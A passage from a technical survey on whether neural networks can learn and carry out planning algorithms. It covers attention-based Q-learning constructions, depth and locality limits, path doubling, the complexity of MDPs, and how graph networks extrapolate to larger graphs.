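The first layer uses ordinary softmax attention to compare those actions. Each transition gives every action a in its next state an attention weight π(a), which is the softmax of the action values divided by the temperature τ, and computes the average of the actions' features with these weights. The second layer uses linear attention to perform the update

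w_new = w + (α/n) Σ φᵢ [ rᵢ + γ Σ π(a) Q(sᵢ′, a) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

Here φᵢ describes the state and action of transition i, and α is the step size. As the temperature τ approaches zero, almost all the attention goes to the best action, and the update becomes ordinary Q-learning. For action values of 0.729 and 0.656, the weighted average is 0.705 with τ = 0.1 and almost exactly 0.729 with τ = 0.01.

Unlike the soft maximum described earlier, this weighted average does not guarantee that each update brings two sets of values closer together, which is the property that made value iteration converge. If two actions differ in value by 2.4τ, raising the better one by a small amount and lowering the other by the same amount changes the average by about 1.2 times that amount. When γ is above about 0.83, an update can therefore move two sets of values further apart.

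One pass through the two layers performs one update. If every state and action has separate features, that update carries information about a reward back only one step. Finding a long route therefore requires feeding the new weights back in many times, with data that cover the whole route.

### Does training find these weights?

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. For example, *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) specifies a transformer that can perform temporal-difference learning for several kinds of robot task with the same weights. The construction adds the same constant to every value estimate, which would not affect a choice between states. The proof does not show whether training would lead to these weights.

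Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove that the average change training would make to their constructed weights approaches zero as the number of layers grows. Training that reached these weights would therefore tend to stay there. But other weights may have the same property, and the proof does not show that training reaches the constructed weights from a random start. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for softmax attention.

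Liang and Lai (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* that training can reach suitable weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. Their transformer performs SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but uses the next action the agent took instead of the best one. Mo and colleagues prove a similar result for soft Q-learning when training adjusts only the essential blocks of weights. Lowering the temperature τ brings their network closer to computing a true maximum but makes it harder to train. In their random tasks, the worst-case number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵, so halving τ multiplies that number by 32.

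Only experiments show what happens from ordinary starting weights. Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained a transformer that repeats one layer 30 times, in 20 runs of 20,000 random tasks each. The average learned weights matched the construction apart from slight noise. They also matched when the training targets were the total rewards observed after each state, so the match was not simply a result of using a temporal-difference rule for training. But the training input listed every state and its exact transition probabilities, so the network did not have to infer them from experience.

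In Xie and colleagues' experiments with softmax attention, a network that repeats one layer three times also learned weights that closely matched the construction, both in their sign pattern and in how they concentrate attention. The sign pattern began to appear only after attention had become fairly concentrated.

Mo and colleagues' network also learned weights close to their construction, and on new tasks its best action nearly always matched Q-learning's. But it was trained to reproduce the results of soft Q-learning updates. The researchers also fixed which parts of the input could attend to which, and set all irrelevant weights to zero. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent can find the remaining weights for a Q-learning update, but not that a transformer trained only to earn rewards would discover such an update.

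## What can a network of limited depth compute, and what is out of its reach?

Some limits on a planning network come from its number of layers and from which cells each layer connects. These limits hold for every setting of the weights, so more training data cannot remove them. Other limits concern which weights training finds in practice, and theorems about these need stronger assumptions.

### How far information travels

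Let the distance between two cells be the larger of their row and column differences. A kernel F cells wide, with F odd, then reaches cells up to distance (F − 1)/2. In a network with K planning layers, a cell's output depends only on rewards within distance

K(F − 1)/2

The proof is by induction on the layers. V₀ is zero everywhere, so it depends on no reward. Suppose each value after layer k − 1 depends only on rewards within (k − 1)(F − 1)/2 cells. Layer k computes a cell's new value from rewards and old values at most (F − 1)/2 cells away, so the new value depends only on rewards within k(F − 1)/2 cells. The proof doesn't rely on the maximum or the weights, so it also covers gated networks. The layers that produce the reward map extend this distance, by two cells for the VIN's two three-by-three layers.

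A network must fail on some maps if its reach is too short. Suppose an agent stands in a ring-shaped corridor with the goal on the opposite side, and a wall just before the goal blocks one of the two routes. If the goal and the wall lie beyond the network's reach, its output at the agent's cell is the same whichever route is blocked. If both cases are equally common, the agent's first move is right at most half the time.

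In a 100 × 100 maze, no two cells are more than 99 rows or columns apart, so with three-by-three kernels and the two input layers, 97 planning layers let every cell depend on the whole map. Value iteration needs 1,800 layers for a route of 1,800 steps, because the goal's value has to follow the open cells. The 5,000-layer network of Wang and colleagues is deep enough for such a route. A corridor that snakes through every second row of the maze would be about 5,000 steps long. Kernels 11 cells wide could reduce the 97 layers to 20 and the 1,800 to 360, provided the kernel at each cell takes account of the walls around it.

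The smaller count is a minimum for any network made of local layers, while the larger one applies to value iteration. Other algorithms can need a number of layers between the two. For example, a network with enough memory in each cell could pass on the map itself instead of values. After 99 layers, every cell would hold all 10,000 zeros and ones, and one large final component could solve the maze from them. That component would have to contain a complete planner, so the real saving is smaller than the layer count suggests. A VIN also has little room to do this, because it stores a single number per cell. The distance limit does not apply to networks that use attention or board-wide averages, because these connect distant cells directly.

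### Combining paths of doubling length

Value iteration extends every path by one step at a time. Joining two known paths end to end is much faster. Let D₀(i, j) be the length of the step from state i to state j if there is one, 0 if i = j, and infinity otherwise. Each round then computes

Dₘ₊₁(i, j) = min over k of [ Dₘ(i, k) + Dₘ(k, j) ]

After m rounds, the table holds the lengths of the shortest paths that use at most 2^m steps. This is true at the start, when m = 0. Each round doubles the step limit, because a path of at most 2^(m+1) steps has a midpoint k that splits it into two parts of at most 2^m steps each, and the update takes the minimum over every k. A shortest path never needs to visit a state twice, so among n states it needs at most n − 1 steps. About log₂(n) rounds are therefore enough to find all shortest path lengths.

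The table shows the distances from cell 1 in the five-cell corridor.

| | To cell 2 | To cell 3 | To cell 4 | To cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After round 1 | 1 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
| After round 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Two rounds replace four updates here, and 11 rounds replace 1,800 updates in the large maze, because 2^11 = 2,048. However, the method needs a table with an entry for every pair of states. For 10,000 cells, the table holds 100 million distances, which take up 400 MB at four bytes each, and every round computes a trillion sums. Eleven rounds take about 150,000 times as many sums as 1,800 updates with four moves per cell, but they also find the routes to every other possible goal.

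Discounting fits into the same scheme if the table records the best total reward Rₘ(i, j) over exactly 2^m steps:

Rₘ₊₁(i, j) = max over k of [ Rₘ(i, k) + γ^(2^m) · Rₘ(k, j) ]

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, ten rounds cover 1,024 steps, and the rewards after that add less than 0.01.

### What a transformer gains from extra depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how a transformer can carry out path doubling. The task is to decide whether a graph with n nodes has a path from one given node to another. The input lists, for all n² pairs, whether an edge connects them, followed by n³ blank positions that serve as working memory. One layer checks for every triple (i, k, j) whether the table already contains paths from i to k and from k to j. The next layer marks i and j as connected if any k passed the check. Repeating these two layers doubles the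 path length each time. With 18 further layers for preparation and output, the total is

18 + 2 log₂(n), with the logarithm rounded up

By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. The 100 × 100 maze would need only 46 layers but also a trillion blank positions, and 2.1 billion nodes would need about 10^28, so memory becomes the limit long before depth does. The construction also decides only whether a path exists, while a planner has to compare path lengths.

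Under standard conjectures of complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide connectivity for graphs of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal show that making the network wider does not help unless the width grows faster than any power of n. Letting it write out about log n intermediate results does not help either. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes related evidence from parallel computing, where all known methods for sparse graphs appear to need a number of communication rounds proportional to log n when each machine has limited memory. The paper also shows that transformers can solve connectivity more efficiently than graph neural networks.

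These results concern which weights exist. To test what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a simpler task, tracking the combined effect of a sequence of reorderings of five objects. They used 100 million training sequences and measured how long a sequence each network could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers. By their fitted formula, a 24-layer network can follow about 310 reorderings. Making a six-layer network eight times as wide raised the length only from about 9 to about 30. The fit uses the best training run for each size, so it describes what training can achieve, not what it usually achieves.

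*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that training can lead a transformer to an algorithmic solution for graph connectivity, but only with the right data. It also cites earlier evidence that the task becomes harder for transformers to learn as graphs get larger.

A network of fixed depth can also run many times and store intermediate results outside itself. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) train a small transformer to carry out one instruction of a planning procedure per run and write the next instructions to an external memory. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to 20 disks, which takes about a million moves (2^20 − 1). The transformer was trained on the steps of the algorithm, so it did not have to discover them. Even a low error rate matters over so many runs. If each run fails with probability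 ε and a later run corrects an error with probability at most c, Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that the failure rate of very long plans is at least about ε/(c + ε). With ε = c = 0.001, at least about half of them fail.

### Chance makes planning harder to parallelise

Path doubling relies on moves whose outcomes are certain. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) prove that parallel algorithms can solve MDPs with such moves very fast, while solving MDPs with random outcomes is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's size. Every problem in P can be easily translated into any P-complete problem, so a highly parallel solution to one P-complete problem would give highly parallel solutions to all of P. Most researchers think no such solution exists.

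An example shows where doubling breaks down. Suppose action A leads to state x or y with equal probability, and action B leads to z. The better action is the one with the larger of ½V(x) + ½V(y) and V(z). With certain outcomes, a planner can find the best way to each midpoint separately and pick a midpoint afterwards. Here it cannot aim for x alone, and the best first half of the plan depends on the values of several midpoints at once. For a fixed policy, the difficulty disappears. Squaring the transition table P repeatedly gives P², P⁴, P⁸ and so on, and

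(I + γP)(I + γ²P²)(I + γ⁴P⁴) …

contains the discounted visit counts for twice as many steps with each factor. So a parallel algorithm can evaluate a policy quickly, but choosing the best policy is hard to parallelise.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers whose depth grows like log n cannot solve P-complete problems unless every problem in P has a highly parallel solution. Together, the two results mean that such transformers almost certainly cannot find exact optimal policies for all MDPs. They do not rule out good approximate plans, or exact plans for the MDPs that occur in practice. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, 66 parallel updates bring every value within 0.01 of its true value, however many states there are. The problem is hard only when the answer must be exact or the discount factor is close to 1.

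A long horizon alone is not an obstacle, even on an ordinary computer. *Solving h horizon stationary markov decision problems* gives a method that finds an H-stage plan within ε of the best in time proportional to log(1/ε) and log(H).

### Too many states to list

All these counts take the number of states as given, but it can be enormous. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a switch on a grid flips its neighbours, and the player has to reach a target pattern. A 4 × 5 grid has 2^20 patterns, about a million, and a 10 × 10 grid has about 10^30. Value iteration with one value per pattern is impossible on the larger grid, however deep the network is.

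The puzzle itself is still easy to solve. The order of the presses does not matter, and pressing a switch twice has no effect, so a solution is just a set of switches, which can be found by solving 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns. A network that represents the switches separately could in principle use this structure, but one that treats each pattern as an unrelated state cannot.

Other problems have no such shortcut. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues classify planning problems by how the input describes the states and what the agent can observe. The problems range from highly parallelisable ones to ones that need exponential memory. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for very compact descriptions, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time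 polynomial in the description's length. Unlike the results on P-completeness, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. It also applies to networks of moderate size, since an ordinary computer can run them.

One remedy is to merge states. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) groups states with similar discounted visit counts. On a 9 × 9 grid with five rooms, this produced one group per room. The agent then plans over the five rooms and uses learned routes to move between them. This leaves fewer states and shortens the plan, but it works best when the problem divides into parts with few connections between them.

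### When distant values become too small

Even with enough layers, the values far from a goal may be too small to use. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, all other moves earn nothing, and the rewarded move lies d steps ahead. The best action is worth γ^d. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route, so its value is γ^(d+2). With γ = 0.95 and d = 150, the best action is worth about 0.0005, and the two values differ by about 0.00004.

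Computers can store such numbers accurately, but the errors in learned values do not usually shrink along with the values, and an error of 0.001 completely hides this gap. The final softmax layer has a similar problem. It must multiply the gap by about 50,000 to give the better of the two moves a probability of 90%. The same factor turns the gap next to the goal into a score difference of almost 5,000, so a single multiplier works poorly in both places.

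A higher discount factor helps up to a point. At 150 steps, the gap peaks at 0.005 when γ is about 0.993, over 100 times its earlier size. For a long route of d steps, even the best discount factor leaves a gap of only about 0.74/d. Storing distances instead of discounted values avoids the shrinkage, because a wrong step then makes the route two steps longer wherever the agent is, but the network still has to distinguish a distance of 150 from 152.

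### Simple dynamics, complicated values

A network can also avoid planning by storing the action values or the policy in its weights. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) shows that this can require a far larger network than storing the rules of the environment.

In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Action 0 shifts all the digits one place left and drops the first. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H = 1/(1 − γ). The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, minus a small penalty whenever it chooses action 1. Every digit eventually moves to the front, so the agent should turn zeros into ones while it can. The optimal policy is to choose action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0. With H = 4, for example, the fifth digit of 0.10110 is 0, so the agent should choose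 action 1, which produces 0.0111 instead of 0.0110.

For each action, a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces. The optimal policy, however, switches back and forth between the actions as the state goes from 0 to 1, and has 2^(H+1) pieces, or about 10^30 when γ = 0.99. Dong and colleagues prove that the width of a network with a fixed number of layers must grow exponentially with H for the network to earn even 92% of the optimal reward.

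A planner with access to the rules does not have to store all these pieces. If it looks k steps ahead before using a stored value function, that function needs only 2^(H−k+1) pieces, so each step of planning halves the number. Trying every sequence of actions would double the computation with each step, so the planner would use less memory but take more time. A deep network could also represent the values by unrolling Bellman updates, since the number of pieces can multiply from layer to layer. Dong and colleagues tried such a design, similar to a VIN, and found it hard to train even on a small problem.

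To see whether such cases are rare, Dong and colleagues generated random environments with at most four pieces per action and a horizon of ten steps. Of 1,000 fully random environments, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to make the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. On one environment whose optimal policy had 765 pieces, Q-learning with 16,384 hidden units did not come close to the optimum after a million runs, but planning three steps ahead with a learned model did. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of capacity, but a network of that size can represent functions with thousands of pieces, so difficult training may be part of the cause.

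The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Dong and colleagues found no robot simulation in which a large enough network failed to represent a good value function. Planning often helped the agent learn from less data, but in several tasks the advantage disappeared once training converged. A complete model can also be harder to represent than the values, because it must include details that never affect the reward, like the lamp in the corridor.

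### Which algorithms are easy to learn?

A network may be able to represent an algorithm and still need too many examples to learn it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, explain differences between designs by algorithmic alignment, which measures how well the parts of a network match the steps of an algorithm. Suppose a network has n parts, and it would carry out the algorithm if each part computed a certain function. The alignment value is

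M = n × the largest number of examples that any part needs to learn its function

A small M means good alignment. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which is essentially value iteration for shortest paths, repeatedly sets each node's distance to the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the connecting edge's length. A graph neural network already applies the same operation to every node and repeats it, so it only has to learn one addition and a minimum, whereas a fully connected network has to learn the whole loop.

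Xu and colleagues prove that about M examples are enough, but their proof makes the generous assumption that the network is trained one part at a time, with the correct result of every intermediate step as the target. The XLVIN executor was trained with such targets, but a VIN learns only from the final action. This may explain why the VIN is harder to train than a gated network, even though it matches value iteration more closely.

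Xu and colleagues used ordinary training without intermediate targets in their experiments. On a game that required finding the lowest-cost path when the costs were unknown, graph networks reached 94% accuracy with four iterations and 95% with seven, although plain Bellman-Ford needs seven. Xu and colleagues explain that four iterations match an optimised version of the algorithm. Doubling the training data from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-iteration network's accuracy by 23%, but raised the accuracy of a network that processes objects separately by only 0.2%.

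The theory has since shaped the design of many networks that imitate algorithms. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) points out that the original argument that graph neural networks match dynamic programming in general rested on a single example, Bellman-Ford.

### Extrapolating to larger graphs

Alignment theory assumes that test problems resemble the training problems. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, remove this assumption for one kind of network. Their simplest case has five adjustable numbers, a, b, c, d and e:

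h(v) = σ( c · min over neighbours u of σ( a·x(u) + b·w(u, v) + d ) + e )

Here x(u) is the current distance of node u, w(u, v) is the length of an edge, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network performs a Bellman-Ford step if ca = cb = 1 and cd + e = 0. Nerem and colleagues prove that eight graphs, each with one or two edges, are enough to test this. If the network's errors on all eight are below ε/20, its output on any graph is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct result, plus or minus ε. This works because a formula with so few adjustable numbers cannot fit all eight graphs and behave very differently on others.

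Larger networks have more freedom, so the theorem for them requires a training loss that adds a fixed penalty for every non-zero weight. Nerem and colleagues calculate the smallest number of non-zero weights that can solve a specific small set of training graphs. They prove that a network whose loss is close enough to the minimum uses only that many, and must carry out K Bellman-Ford steps almost exactly. In their experiments, gradient descent with a similar penalty on large weights found such solutions.

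The guarantee covers graphs of any size, but only routes of up to K steps, so a network trained for K = 10 cannot compute the distance to a node 50 steps away. Its output could be fed back in to cover longer routes, but the errors would build up, and an error of 0.1% per pass could reach about 10% after 100 passes. The theorem also assumes known edge lengths, correct distances as training targets and a minimum operation built into the network. It therefore doesn't cover a VIN that learns from images and expert moves, and the VIN's poor results on crowded maps show that such a guarantee could not hold in general.

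### Policies with too little computation

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, study policies with a limited number of computation steps per decision. They describe a policy as a program that reads a state of n bits and chooses between two actions. One theorem implies, for example, that some MDP has an optimal policy that takes about n³ steps, while every policy limited to n² steps earns arbitrarily less reward. Program length also has a fixed limit, so a policy cannot compensate for having fewer steps by storing an unlimited number of answers.

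A second theorem, on generalization, shows that in some tasks the best policy with too little computation does as well as the optimal one on all training problems, but arbitrarily worse on infinitely many problems with longer routes. Perfect training results therefore do not show that a policy has enough computation for longer problems.

The proofs use artificial tasks, as does the later theorem of Rusch and colleagues, so they do not show that mazes or Sokoban belong to this class. They also count the steps of a sequential program. A wide network performs many operations in parallel, so the theorems do not directly give a minimum number of layers.

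Ghugare and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network that applies one gated layer repeatedly. On the hardest tasks, increasing the repetitions from one to ten raised success rates up to tenfold without adding weights. On 4 × 5 Lights Out, the network with ten repetitions solved 72.3% of the training tasks. A network with separate layers solved 0.3%, despite using about twice as much computation and five times as many weights, so computation alone does not explain the results. The form of the repeated layer also matters, since the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers used an ungated layer instead.

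Extra computation might also help indirectly, by leading the agent to collect better data. Ghugare and colleagues tested this by training a network on data that a different agent had collected. A network with five repetitions did well even when the agent that collected its data used only one and performed poorly. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network could compute with the data.

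They also measured how much reward an agent loses by using one repetition instead of five for a few moves. In a box-moving task, the loss was greatest in the first half of a run, when a wrong move is hardest to undo, and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their places.
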